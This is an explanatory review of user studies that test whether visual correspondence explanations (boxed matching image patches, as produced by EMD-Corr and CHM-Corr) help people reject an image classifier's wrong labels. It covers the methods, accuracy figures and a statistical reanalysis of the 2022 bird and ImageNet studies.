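# Do visual correspondences help people reject an AI's wrong image classifications? The evidence from user studies

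## What does a user see, and what counts as rejecting a wrong prediction?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a photo, such as "tow truck" or "Olive-sided Flycatcher", usually with a confidence score. Because classifiers make mistakes, designers often let a person make the final decision and give that person more information than the label. Visual correspondences show how the new photo resembles photos in the classifier's training data. The program retrieves similar photos and draws boxes that link parts of the new photo to the matching parts of each retrieved photo, such as a wing to a wing or a head to a head. To test whether this helps, researchers show people a series of labels, some of them wrong, and count how often people reject the wrong ones.

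*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) includes a trial in which two classifiers gave a photo of a phoebe (genus *Sayornis*) the same wrong label, Olive-sided Flycatcher. Four people saw the label next to unmarked training photos of Olive-sided Flycatchers that the first classifier had ranked as most similar, and all four accepted it. Three other people saw flycatcher photos that the second classifier had ranked highest, with boxes marking the matched parts, and all three rejected the label.

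This example was hand-picked. The paper's appendix prints it with seven other bird photos, and in all eight cases everyone who saw plain photos was wrong and everyone who saw boxes was right. Only two to four people judged each photo with each display, and three people guessing at random would all answer "no" one time in eight. A few pages later, the appendix shows another *Sayornis* photo that the second classifier labelled correctly, and all three people with boxes rejected the label. The two groups in the flycatcher trial also saw different training photos, because each classifier chose its own, and the paper points to the greater variety of the second set. The trial therefore illustrates the task well but is poor evidence about the effect of the boxes.

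### The accept-or-reject task

In the bird version of the 2022 correspondence study, each trial began with six photos of the species named in the AI's label, so that users who didn't know the species could see roughly what it looks like. For everyday objects, users saw three photos and a one-sentence dictionary definition. The next screen showed the photo to be classified, the AI's label, a confidence score and, for most groups, an explanation. Users then answered a single question on that screen, of the form "Is this junco?", choosing "yes" to accept the label or "no" to reject it.

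To reject a prediction, the user only has to answer "no", without naming the bird or giving a reason. If the AI calls a phoebe a flycatcher, a "no" counts as a correct rejection even from someone who has never heard of a phoebe. It also counts if the user says "no" to every blurry photo and this happens to be one of them. Predictions are scored as right or wrong using the dataset's own labels, which are not perfect. For everyday objects, the 2022 study used a revised set of labels because the original ones sometimes mislead people.

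*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this yes-or-no task a "distinction task". *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) had already used that term for a different task, in which users saw four predictions for one photo, each with its explanation but without the class names, and had to pick the correct one. Scores on the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because guessing scores 25% on the *HIVE* task and 50% on a yes-or-no task with as many right labels as wrong ones.

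Each accept-or-reject trial has four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented, for a user who judges 200 labels of which half are wrong.

| | AI's label is right | AI's label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 80 | 60 |
| User rejects | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The user answered correctly in 80 + 40 = 120 of 200 trials, an accuracy of 60%. The user rejected 40 of the 100 wrong labels (right-hand column), so the correct rejection rate is 40%. The user also rejected 20 of the 100 correct labels (left-hand column), which gives a false rejection rate of 20%. Accepting the other 60 wrong labels counts as over-reliance, so the over-reliance rate is 100% minus the correct rejection rate, or 60%.

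These are all counts of what people did. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) distinguishes reliance, which an observer can measure from accepted and rejected suggestions, from trust, which is a feeling that users report. A user can report deep distrust and still accept many suggestions in a row. Some studies use other names for the same quantities. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) plots "agreement" with correct predictions against "recovery" from incorrect ones. Agreement is one minus the false rejection rate. Recovery equals the correct rejection rate when there are only two possible answers. With more than two, it can be lower, because a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

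The share of all labels a user accepts is easy to confuse with the share of wrong labels they accept. The invented user accepted 70% of all labels (140 of 200) but 60% of the wrong ones. The *PCNN* paper quotes a figure from the 2022 study as the rate at which users accepted wrong labels, but the table it comes from counts acceptances over all trials.

### Why always saying yes can score 50% or 85%

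Accuracy has a further catch, which is that it depends on how many wrong labels the researchers put in the test. Call the base rate of errors *e*, the correct rejection rate *c* and the false rejection rate *f*. Then

accuracy = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e* × *c*

The first term covers the right labels that the user accepts, and the second covers the wrong labels that the user rejects.

For a user who accepts every label, *c* and *f* are both zero, so accuracy is 1 − *e*. This user scores 50% on a test set where half the labels are wrong, and 85% on an unfiltered sample of labels from an AI that is 85% accurate, without exercising any judgement in either case.

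When half the labels are wrong, the invented user from the table scores 60%, compared with 50% for a user who accepts everything. When 15% are wrong, the invented user scores 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 74%, which is 11 points worse than accepting everything. The score is worse because false rejections now outnumber correct ones. In every 100 labels, the invented user rejects 17 of the 85 correct labels and only 6 of the 15 wrong ones.

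A user does better than accepting every label only when *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of wrong labels the user rejects, and *f* is the share of right labels the user rejects. If the AI is 85% accurate, a user who rejects 5% of right labels has to reject a little over 28% of wrong ones to do better. A user who rejects 20% of right labels cannot do better, even by rejecting every wrong one. Showing that a display makes people reject more wrong labels is therefore not enough to show that it helps them.

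On a half-wrong test set, the formula simplifies to 50% plus half the difference between *c* and *f*. A user who rejects at random scores 50% on average, however often they reject, which gives researchers a simple baseline. The even split also gives users more wrong predictions to judge, since 30 photos from an AI that is 85% accurate would include only four or five errors. The 2022 correspondence study sampled 300 right and 300 wrong predictions for each classifier on each of its two datasets, although its standard bird classifier was right on 85.83% of the test photos. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) had a proportion of errors closer to ordinary use. Each participant classified ten items, eight that the AI got right and two that it got wrong, so someone who always followed the AI would score 80%.

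Researchers can convert results from one mix of correct and wrong predictions to another. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, whose yes-or-no task the 2022 study adopted, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) sorted their natural photos into six groups by whether the AI was right and how confident it was. They measured users' accuracy in each group, then weighted the groups by how common they are in the full dataset. This conversion assumes that people would behave the same way if errors were rare, but they may check less carefully after seeing many correct labels in a row.

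### What the screen can show

The simplest display shows only the predicted label and a confidence score. The meaning of the score depends on the classifier. For a standard classifier, it is the probability the network assigns to its top label. For the example-based classifiers in the 2022 study, it is the share of the 20 top-ranked training photos that carry the predicted label, so two out of 20 appears as 10%.

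A heatmap colours the input photo to mark the pixels that supposedly matter for the label. GradCAM, a widely used method, computes one from the network's internal activations and gradients. The user can see where the supposed evidence is but has to work out what it is.

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the training photos from the predicted class that are most similar to the input, whole and unmarked. The 2021 study used three photos and the 2022 study up to five. A correspondence explanation also shows up to five such photos, and adds boxes linking five patches of the input to the matching patches in each photo. The 2022 study also tested a version with the same photos but the boxes hidden, and comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the boxes.

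Prototypes are small patches of training images that a model has learned to treat as typical of a class. The model scores a new photo by how closely its regions resemble those patches. One such model, ProtoPNet, has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, and its full explanation of one prediction includes all ten, with their source images, similarity heatmaps, scores and weights. Kim and colleagues removed most of this detail before showing the explanations to people.

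### The photos, and why birds are harder than tow trucks

Three collections of photos recur in these studies. ImageNet has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, roughly half of them man-made things. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) has 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. Stanford Dogs is a subset of ImageNet that covers 120 breeds.

Most people can check an ImageNet label by looking at the image. If the AI labels a tow truck as a cab, a user who knows what both look like can reject the label without an explanation. Labels are harder to check in fine-grained datasets such as CUB, where every class is a kind of bird, and Stanford Dogs, where every class is a kind of dog, because the classes share nearly every feature a lay person would think to look at. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) gives an extreme example. The typical Indigo Bunting and the typical Blue Grosbeak have identical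 entries in CUB's list of visual attributes, and the authors had to consult a birdwatching website to learn that the grosbeak has a bigger, heavier beak.

Suppose the AI labels a Blue Grosbeak as an Indigo Bunting. A user who doesn't know that the two species have different beaks has little to go on, because both are blue and the screen shows only buntings as examples, with no mention of grosbeaks. Visible differences can also mislead. Two dogs of the same breed can differ more in age, coat and pose than two dogs of different but similar breeds, so a difference between the input and an example doesn't always mean the label is wrong.

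Kim and colleagues chose bird species partly so that people would have to use the explanation instead of what they already knew. A result on birds is therefore evidence of how a display works for people who could hardly do the task without it. An ornithologist might use the same boxes quite differently.

### Three kinds of human accuracy

Unaided human accuracy is the accuracy of people who see no AI output. Bogani and colleagues measured it with a separate group who classified the same items without AI support. This measure is hard to apply to an accept-or-reject task, because without an AI label there is nothing to reject, and on CUB an unaided person would have to choose among 200 species. Bogani and colleagues avoided this problem by using only two species, Le Conte's Sparrow and Savannah Sparrow, so that rejecting one amounts to choosing the other.

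AI-assisted human accuracy is the accuracy of people who see the AI's output and then decide every case themselves. All the accept-or-reject scores described above measure this, but studies use conflicting names for it. The 2022 study labels its table of these scores "human-only" because a human makes every final decision. The 2021 study, which has an almost identical task and two of the same authors, calls them "human-AI team accuracy". Bogani and colleagues also use "human-AI team" to mean people who decide with the AI's help.

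Human-AI team accuracy, in the sense that the 2022 study gives it, divides the work. The AI's label stands whenever its confidence reaches a chosen threshold, and people accept or reject the rest. If the AI handles a share *X* of the photos,

team accuracy = *X* × (AI accuracy on its share) + (1 − *X*) × (human accuracy on the remainder)

As a hypothetical example, if an AI keeps 90% of the photos and is right on 92% of those, and people judge the other 10% correctly 60% of the time, the team is 88.8% accurate. People contribute only 6 of those percentage points. Their accuracy is also measured only on photos the AI was unsure about, which may be much harder or much easier for people than the average photo.

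The names matter most for claims of complementarity, meaning that a human and an AI together do better than either alone. The 2022 study reports a team more accurate than "human-alone", but all of its participants, even those with the simplest display, saw the AI's label and confidence before they answered.

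## How does a classifier produce correspondences that a person can inspect?

An ordinary image classifier gives a photo a score for each class, and any explanation has to be added afterwards. In the 2022 correspondence study, Nguyen and colleagues built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that first find matching parts in the new photo and in labelled training photos, then work out the label from those matches. The boxes on the user's screen mark parts used in this calculation. The two classifiers share most of their steps but differ in how they match the parts.

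### From 50 similar photos to one label

Both classifiers use ResNet-50, a common neural network, to describe photos in numbers. Near its end, the network divides a photo into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each of the 49 squares, or patches, with a list of 2,048 numbers. The average of the 49 lists describes the photo as a whole. The classifiers then go through five steps:

1. Compare the new photo with every training photo, using the whole-photo lists, and rank the training photos by distance.
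2. Keep the 50 closest.
3. Re-rank those 50 by how well their patches match patches of the new photo.
4. Count the labels among the top 20. The most common one is the prediction.
5. Show the user up to five of the highest-ranked photos with that label, with five pairs of boxes for each.

The distance in step 1 is the cosine distance. For a new photo *Q* and a training photo *G*, described by the lists *f*(*Q*) and *f*(*G*), it is

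*D*(*Q*, *G*) = 1 − [*f*(*Q*) · *f*(*G*)] / [‖*f*(*Q*)‖ ‖*f*(*G*)‖]

It is 0 when the two lists are proportional to each other, and it rises towards 1 as they have less in common.

The study's baseline, a k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN), skips step 3. It counts the labels of the top 20 photos in the first ranking and shows up to five of those photos without boxes. Any difference in accuracy between kNN and the two correspondence classifiers therefore comes from the re-ranking.

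The team chose 20 votes and a shortlist of 50 because those values gave the best accuracy among the few they tried. They chose the number of boxes to suit users, after preliminary trials in which 9, 16 or 25 pairs per photo made the picture too crowded to read and three pairs gave people too little information. The visualisation in Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen's code release, *visual correspondence XAI*, shows a copy of the input above each training photo and marks corresponding boxes in the same colour.

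The confidence score is the winning label's share of the 20 votes, and it can be very low. In one of the paper's examples, a sketch of a trilobite, CHM-Corr found only two trilobites among its top 20 photos. It still labeled the sketch correctly, because no other class had more than two votes. The screen would show 10% confidence and two example photos instead of five, but a 10% score doesn't mean that labels with that score are right 10% of the time. Ties are possible with so few votes, and in the demo code for CHM-Corr, *added CHM classification*, the class with the lower index number wins them.

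### EMD-Corr: measure every pair of patches, then find the matches

EMD-Corr computes the cosine distance between each of the 49 patches of the input and each of the 49 patches of a training photo, 2,401 pairs in all. It then uses the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) to determine which pairs count as matches.

Imagine each patch of the input as a heap of earth and each patch of the training photo as a hole. More important patches have bigger heaps or bigger holes. Moving one unit of earth from heap *i* to hole *j* costs *d*ᵢⱼ, the cosine distance between the two patches, and *f*ᵢⱼ is the amount moved. EMD-Corr looks for the cheapest way to move everything, which means making this sum as small as possible:

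cost = Σᵢ Σⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ × *f*ᵢⱼ, with every *f*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and all the *f*ᵢⱼ adding up to 1

Earth from a wing patch will mostly go to patches that look like a wing, because moves between similar patches add less to the total being minimized. A large *f*ᵢⱼ therefore tends to mean that two patches are both important and alike. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds an approximate solution by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of the flow table until their totals match the sizes of the heaps and holes. Nguyen and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds.

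The patch weights come from a cross-correlation map. A patch of the input gets a large weight if it resembles the training photo as a whole, and a patch of the training photo gets a large weight if it resembles the whole input. The weights therefore change from one training photo to the next, and background patches can get weight too. When the team gave all patches equal weight, EMD-Corr's accuracy fell from 84.98% to 79.72% on the bird dataset CUB, but by less than half a percentage point on ImageNet.

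EMD-Corr then keeps only *L*, the five pairs with the largest flow, and scores the training photo by

*d*(EMD) = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ × *f*ᵢⱼ, over the five pairs in *L*

A lower score puts the photo higher in the new ranking. Earlier methods of this kind added up all 2,401 pairs, too many for a person to check by eye. Adding up only five changed accuracy only slightly, from 85.42% to 84.98% on CUB and from 74.59% to 74.93% on ImageNet.

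As printed, the formula for the shortened sum doesn't divide by the amount of earth that the five pairs move, so a training photo can rank higher even though its boxed patches are less alike. Suppose one photo's top five pairs together carry 40% of the earth at a distance of 0.2, for a score of 0.08. In another photo, the flow spreads thinly over many patches, and the top five pairs together carry only 10%, at a distance of 0.5. Their score is 0.05, so the second photo ranks higher.

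### An example in which re-ranking changes the label

In one of the paper's examples, kNN labelled a photo of an ibex, a wild goat, against a cloudy blue sky as "parachute" because its nearest training photos were parachutes in similar skies. Both correspondence classifiers got it right. The numbers below are invented to show how this can happen. To keep the table small, the shortlist has five photos instead of 50, the top three vote instead of the top 20, and each score uses two pairs of patches instead of five. The flows are 0.3 and 0.2 for every photo.

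| Training photo | Whole-photo distance | First pair (*d* × *f*) | Second pair (*d* × *f*) | Patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute A | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Parachute B | 0.22 | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.27 |
| Ibex C | 0.25 | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Ibex D | 0.27 | 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Parachute E | 0.30 | 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.29 |

Ranking by whole-photo distance puts A, B and C in the top three, so "parachute" wins by two votes to one. Re-ranking by patch score changes the top three to C, D and B, so "ibex" wins by the same margin, and the confidence is again two out of three. The user then sees ibexes C and D with their boxes, but not parachute B, which was also in the top three and voted for the other label.

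Re-ranking doesn't always stop the background from affecting the label. The appendix also has a photo of a centipede that kNN labelled "lionfish" because of the red behind it. EMD-Corr made the same mistake, and only CHM-Corr labelled the photo correctly.

### CHM-Corr: find the matches, then measure them

CHM-Corr reverses the order, starting with a separate neural network, Convolutional Hough Matching (CHM), that only finds corresponding points in two images. CHM compares features at all positions in both images, then checks which candidate matches agree with each other. If a bird's head sits further left and looks larger in the second photo, a match for the wing scores higher if it implies the same shift and change in size. EMD-Corr has no such check, since it compares patches by how alike they are, regardless of where they are.

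CHM-Corr uses this network to carry the centre of each of the input's 49 patches over to a point in the training photo. The patch that contains that point becomes the match, so there are 49 matches to consider instead of 2,401 pairs. The classifier then drops unimportant patches. It computes a cross-correlation map for the input, which the demo code rescales to run from 0 to 1, and discards every patch below 0.55. For each remaining patch *i* with match *m*(*i*), it computes the cosine similarity of the ResNet-50 features, and the score of the training photo is

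*s*(CHM) = ⅕ Σ cos(*q*ᵢ, *g*ₘ₍ᵢ₎), over the five pairs with the highest similarity

Here, a higher score is better. The paper's main text describes the score as a sum, while its appendix and demo code use an average, but the ranking is the same because there are always five pairs. The exact threshold also matters little. When Nguyen and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 0.8, accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photos stayed between 73.78% and 74.52%.

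The team picked CHM over two other matching networks available in 2022 because it was the fastest and gave the best accuracy. *Semantic Correspondence* (2025), a survey of this kind of matching, proposes a baseline that achieves state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks. Someone building CHM-Corr today would have stronger matching methods to start from, though better matching wouldn't necessarily make a better classifier.

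### How much of the decision the boxes show

Explanations that a designer adds afterwards can be unfaithful, meaning they don't reflect how the classifier reached its answer. The example photos in the 2021 study of heatmaps were unfaithful because the classifier hadn't used them to choose its label. Correspondence displays are more faithful because the boxed pairs are the terms in the formula that sets a training photo's place in the new ranking, and that ranking determines which photos' labels count in the vote.

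The boxes explain only the patch comparison. The display doesn't show the earlier step, which picks the 50 candidates by whole-photo similarity. If parachutes in blue skies take all 50 places, the patch comparison can't find an ibex. The display also leaves out most of the vote. A label can win with eight votes out of 20, and the user then sees five of the eight photos behind it and none of the 12 against it. If seven of those 12 show one similar species, the user might hesitate on seeing them, but the display shows only a confidence of 40%. Some later displays do include examples from rival classes.

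The choice of boxes is also one-sided. CHM-Corr shows the five most similar pairs, and EMD-Corr shows the pairs with the largest flow, which also favours similar ones. If the AI labels a Blue Grosbeak as an Indigo Bunting and the two beaks match poorly, the boxes will probably show five pairs of blue feathers instead, and the user will have to look outside them to see that the beaks differ.

The boxes also don't explain why two patches count as alike. The classifier computes similarity by comparing two lists of 2,048 numbers, and the result could reflect colour, texture, shape or something a person wouldn't notice. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) calls the interpretability of prototype networks, which also compare image parts, deceiving because nothing forces the model's measure of similarity to agree with a human one. The same objection applies to correspondences.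 A box can also suggest too much precision. The later layers of a ResNet-50 combine information from an area much larger than one grid square, so two patches may match partly because of what lies around them.

A smaller problem is that the demo code can display pairs that added nothing to the score. It sets the similarity of every discarded patch to zero and then draws the five highest-scoring pairs, so if fewer than five patches pass the threshold, it fills the remaining boxes with pairs from discarded patches. How often this happens depends on the photos, and a user cannot tell these boxes from the others.

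### Accuracy in 2022

The figures below are the percentages of photos each classifier labelled correctly in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. They show what these methods could do in 2022 with a network that was already several years old.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 85.83 | 85.46 | 84.98 | 83.27 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
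| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons) | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| DAmageNet (altered to mislead) | 5.93 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| Adversarial Patch | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |

On ordinary photos, both correspondence classifiers were slightly less accurate than ResNet-50. The largest gap was CHM-Corr's on CUB, at 2.56 percentage points, or about 150 more mistakes on the 5,794 test photos. This gap makes it harder to judge whether boxes help people, because users of the classifier with the more informative display also have more mistakes to catch.

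The last four rows are out-of-distribution tests, in which the photos differ from the training data, and the correspondence classifiers were more accurate on these. For the Adversarial Patch test, the team pasted onto ImageNet photos a small round pattern designed to make ResNet-50 classify any photo as "toaster". ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 55.04%, while CHM-Corr scored 59.86%. In one example, kNN labelled a hen "toaster", while EMD-Corr matched the hen's head and neck rather than the pattern.

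kNN reached 59.30% without any patch matching. Of CHM-Corr's 4.82-point lead over ResNet-50, 4.26 points come from looking up similar photos and only 0.56 from comparing their parts. Part of the lead may also come from the attack, which targets ResNet-50's own answers, and these depend on a final layer that the other three classifiers don't use. ImageNet-R provides better evidence that comparing patches helps, because kNN was level with ResNet-50 there and the patch comparison added about 1.5 points.

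The paper says its classifiers consistently beat ResNet-50 on unusual images, and they do on the four sets in the table. Their advantage is less clear in the appendix's smaller tests, which use 5,000 photos each. On ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in odd poses and settings, ResNet-50 scored 36.54%, EMD-Corr 36.56% and CHM-Corr 35.60%. On slightly blurred ImageNet photos, ResNet-50 scored higher than both.

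Better features improved accuracy far more than any of this. The CUB results above used a ResNet-50 trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photos. With features learned from ImageNet instead, kNN classified only 54.72% of the same birds correctly. EMD-Corr reached 60.29% with these weaker features, but CHM-Corr reached only 53.65%, less than kNN. So patch comparison can partly make up for poor features, depending on the method.

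### Bird experts' keypoints did worse

CUB's photos are labeled with the locations of body parts, so the researchers could test how well CHM-Corr chooses patches automatically. They built a variant, CHM-Corr+, that instead compares five parts a birdwatcher would look at, including the beak, tail and right wing. It was 81.54% accurate on CUB, compared with 83.27% for CHM-Corr. Using 10 or 15 parts raised its accuracy to a little over 82%.

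The paper calls this strong evidence that the automatic patches are more important than the experts' keypoints, but the result is more limited, because CHM-Corr+ uses the same list of parts for every species and has fewer than five patches when the bird's pose hides some parts. An expert would look for whatever distinguishes a species from similar ones. In one failure, CHM-Corr+ labelled a White-necked Raven as a Common Raven because its patches missed the white feathers on the neck. In another, poor keypoints made it compare mostly background. However, CHM-Corr+ correctly classified a Pelagic Cormorant that CHM-Corr got wrong because none of CHM-Corr's five patches covered the face.

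CHM-Corr's patches don't have to be on the bird. A patch of water or foliage may help the classifier, because species differ in where people photograph them. But a user who sees a box around some leaves has to decide whether the leaves support the classification. The boxes that are best for accuracy may not be the easiest for a person to judge.

### Running time

All this matching is slow. Nguyen and colleagues timed 1,000 photos on a single V100, a data-centre graphics card.

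| Step | ImageNet (seconds) | CUB (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, complete | 9 | 9 |
| kNN with a fast search library | 17 | 10 |
| EMD-Corr, re-ranking only | 2,219 | 1,928 |
| CHM-Corr, re-ranking only | 10,643 | 6,921 |

EMD-Corr takes about two seconds to re-rank candidates for an ImageNet photo and CHM-Corr takes more than ten, whereas ResNet-50 classifies the photo in about nine milliseconds. Most of that re-ranking time goes to matching each input against 50 candidates. A person who is going to study the screen anyway might not mind waiting a few seconds. The delay matters more when the AI decides most cases alone, because the confidence score depends on the re-ranking and the classifier has to complete it for every photo, including those that no human will see.

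The classifiers use pretrained networks and need no further training. Their information about the classes comes from a folder of labelled photos, which a designer can correct, extend or replace without retraining.

### Interpretable classifiers on CUB in 2025 and 2026

More recent interpretable bird classifiers mostly learn typical parts or features in advance, instead of searching through whole training photos. Some researchers no longer accept that a model has to give up accuracy to be interpretable. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its prototype model is more accurate than the ordinary networks it builds on, across five fine-grained datasets that include CUB. Zimmermann and colleagues start from DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, and describe each class with five features from a shared set of 50. They report higher accuracy than a standard linear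 classifier achieves on the same DINOv2 features. Their model's descriptions of Brewer's Blackbird and Rusty Blackbird share four of their five features, and the feature that distinguishes Brewer's Blackbird responds to the beak, as a field guide would suggest.

Not every new model beats the 2022 figures. *Diverse by Design* (2026) reports 81.57% accuracy on CUB for its prototype classifier, or 81.69% with training that steers it towards the bird and away from the background, both below EMD-Corr's 84.98%. This gap is weak evidence about which method is better, because EMD-Corr used features from iNaturalist, and changing the features alone moved kNN's accuracy by more than 30 points. *OPAL* and *DINO-QPM* are more informative because each compares an interpretable model with an ordinary one built on the same network. On that evidence, the small loss of accuracy in 2022 was specific to those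 classifiers, and an interpretable model does not have to be less accurate.

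## What did the first large study of correspondences find?

In the 2022 correspondence study, people were about four percentage points more accurate at judging bird labels when they saw example photos with boxes than when they saw the same photos without them. On ImageNet, whose categories are more familiar to most people, the boxes made no clear difference, and users who saw no explanation were the most accurate.

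### Six displays and 709 users

Nguyen and colleagues tested six displays on ImageNet and the bird dataset CUB. The displays differed in which classifier supplied the label and what appeared beside it.

| Display | Classifier | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | None |
| kNN | kNN | Up to five similar training photos |
| EMD-NN | EMD-Corr | Up to five re-ranked training photos, boxes hidden |
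| EMD-Corr | EMD-Corr | The same re-ranked photos, with boxes |
| CHM-NN | CHM-Corr | Up to five re-ranked training photos, boxes hidden |
| CHM-Corr | CHM-Corr | The same re-ranked photos, with boxes |

The team recruited native English speakers without special expertise through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and offered $13.50 an hour. Users went through five training examples and a short entry test. Those who passed judged 30 more photos, and only these 30 count in the results. Between 57 and 60 users worked with each display on each dataset.

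The test photos came from random samples of 300 right and 300 wrong predictions per classifier. For ImageNet, the team first removed greyscale and low-resolution photos. It also removed photos that appear in the training set, because kNN would have retrieved a copy of the input as its best example. For CUB, it sampled from all 5,794 test photos. Sixty people judging 30 photos each make 1,800 judgements, so only about three people judged each photo with each display. The study's main evidence is therefore in the group averages.

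To compare groups, the team calculated each user's accuracy and applied the Mann-Whitney U test. This test ranks the users of two groups together and checks whether one group ranks higher than expected by chance. It counts each person once rather than counting all 30 answers separately, which matters because one person's answers are related. For example, someone inclined to say "yes" will tend to do so throughout.

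The team also planned to drop anyone who scored 55% or less in the main test, since that is close to guessing. This removed six of the 360 people who had passed the ImageNet entry test but none of the 355 who had passed the one for CUB. It is surprising that no one was removed for CUB, where the average score was only about 66% and individual scores varied widely, so the team may not have applied the rule there.

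### Hiding the boxes to measure their effect

The boxes are only one possible reason why CHM-Corr users might score higher than kNN users. The two groups also judged different photos, because the team sampled each classifier's right and wrong predictions separately, and they saw different example photos and confidence scores. Comparing CHM-Corr users with ResNet-50 users has the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that these differences in photos and AI decisions can influence user accuracy.

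EMD-NN and CHM-NN, where "NN" stands for nearest neighbours, avoid most of this problem. CHM-NN users saw the CHM-Corr classifier's labels, confidence scores and example photos, but not its boxes. If CHM-Corr users do better than CHM-NN users by more than chance would produce, the boxes are the likely reason. EMD-Corr and EMD-NN can be compared in the same way, so the study tests the effect of the boxes twice on each dataset, with different people and a different matching method each time.

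Some of the "box effect" could come from the layout. The published visualisations repeat the input photo above each boxed example. If users saw the same layout, it would also have made it easier to compare the input with each example.

### Birds

The table gives average user accuracy on CUB, where always accepting the AI's label would score 50%. The standard deviation shows how much accuracy varied among users in each group.

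| Display | Users | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Correct rejection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 60 | 65.50 | 7.46 | 41.22 |
| kNN | 59 | 64.75 | 7.14 | 33.22 |
| EMD-NN, boxes hidden | 59 | 64.12 | 7.07 | 35.37 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 58 | 67.64 | 7.44 | 50.34 |
| CHM-NN, boxes hidden | 60 | 65.72 | 8.14 | 38.78 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 59 | 69.72 | 9.08 | 53.45 |

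Showing the boxes raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points for CHM and 3.5 for EMD. Approximate 95% intervals, calculated here from the published averages and deviations, run from 0.9 to 7.1 points for CHM and from 0.9 to 6.2 points for EMD. The true effect could therefore range from well under one extra right answer in 30 to about two.

Individual users differed by much more than this. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the CHM-Corr group, who saw boxes, would outscore a random person from the CHM-NN group about 63% of the time (own arithmetic). The figure for the EMD pair is also about 63%.

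Six groups make 15 possible pairs on each dataset, so a few pairs could show statistically significant differences by chance. This is less of a concern for the two box comparisons, because the team added the hidden-box groups specifically to make them. If the boxes had no effect, each comparison would have about a 1% chance of showing a gap this large (own arithmetic). The effect is also similar in size in both.

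The paper reports that both correspondence displays beat every other display on CUB and that all the differences were statistically significant. The evidence is solid for CHM-Corr, which beat ResNet-50 by 4.2 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.2. It is weaker for EMD-Corr, which beat ResNet-50 by 2.1 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 4.8 (own arithmetic). A Mann-Whitney test can disagree with such an interval because it compares ranks instead of averages, but a lead this small could easily be due to chance.

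The boxes didn't help with the mix-ups that people found hardest to catch. For each display, Nguyen and colleagues list the five that users missed most often. The same five appear for CHM-NN and CHM-Corr, including a Great Grey Shrike labelled as a Loggerhead Shrike and a California Gull labelled as a Western Gull. Across the five, users with hidden boxes accepted the wrong label 70 times and users with visible boxes accepted it 76 times. The list doesn't show how many people judged each mix-up, but the two groups were almost the same size. The improvement must have come from other errors, probably between species that are easier to tell apart.

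### Everyday objects

On ImageNet, accuracy was higher in every group.

| Display | Users | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Correct rejection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 60 | 81.56 | 5.54 | 70.28 |
| kNN | 59 | 75.76 | 8.55 | 56.19 |
| EMD-NN, boxes hidden | 57 | 77.72 | 8.27 | 59.80 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 59 | 78.87 | 6.57 | 63.14 |
| CHM-NN, boxes hidden | 60 | 77.56 | 6.91 | 58.66 |
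| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 59 | 77.23 | 7.56 | 59.82 |

Here the boxes changed accuracy by −0.3 points for CHM, with an interval from −2.9 to 2.3, and by about +1.2 points for EMD, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.9 (own arithmetic). Neither difference is statistically significant, but both intervals include a gain of two points, so the study cannot rule out a small benefit.

The evidence that boxes help more with birds than with everyday objects is also weaker than it looks in the two tables. The box effect was larger on CUB than on ImageNet by 4.3 points for CHM (interval 0.3 to 8.4) and by 2.4 points for EMD (interval −1.4 to 6.2; own arithmetic).

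EMD-Corr users scored 3.1 points higher than kNN users on ImageNet. The paper reports this difference as significant and presents it as evidence that correspondence explanations are more useful than plain examples. However, EMD-NN users, who saw no boxes, scored 2.0 points higher than kNN users, so most of the 3.1-point lead came from differences other than the boxes, such as the choice of example photos or the predictions that users had to judge.

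On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 group, which saw no explanation, was the most accurate. It beat the EMD-Corr group by 2.7 points and the kNN group by 5.8 points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that explanations hurt accuracy when people already know most of the classes. This is plausible, since a person who knows what a cab looks like gains little from five photos of cabs and may be misled by them. But the ResNet-50 group also judged a different set of errors, and the 2021 study by two of the same authors, which used a single classifier for all its displays, found that example photos improved accuracy on ImageNet compared with no explanation.

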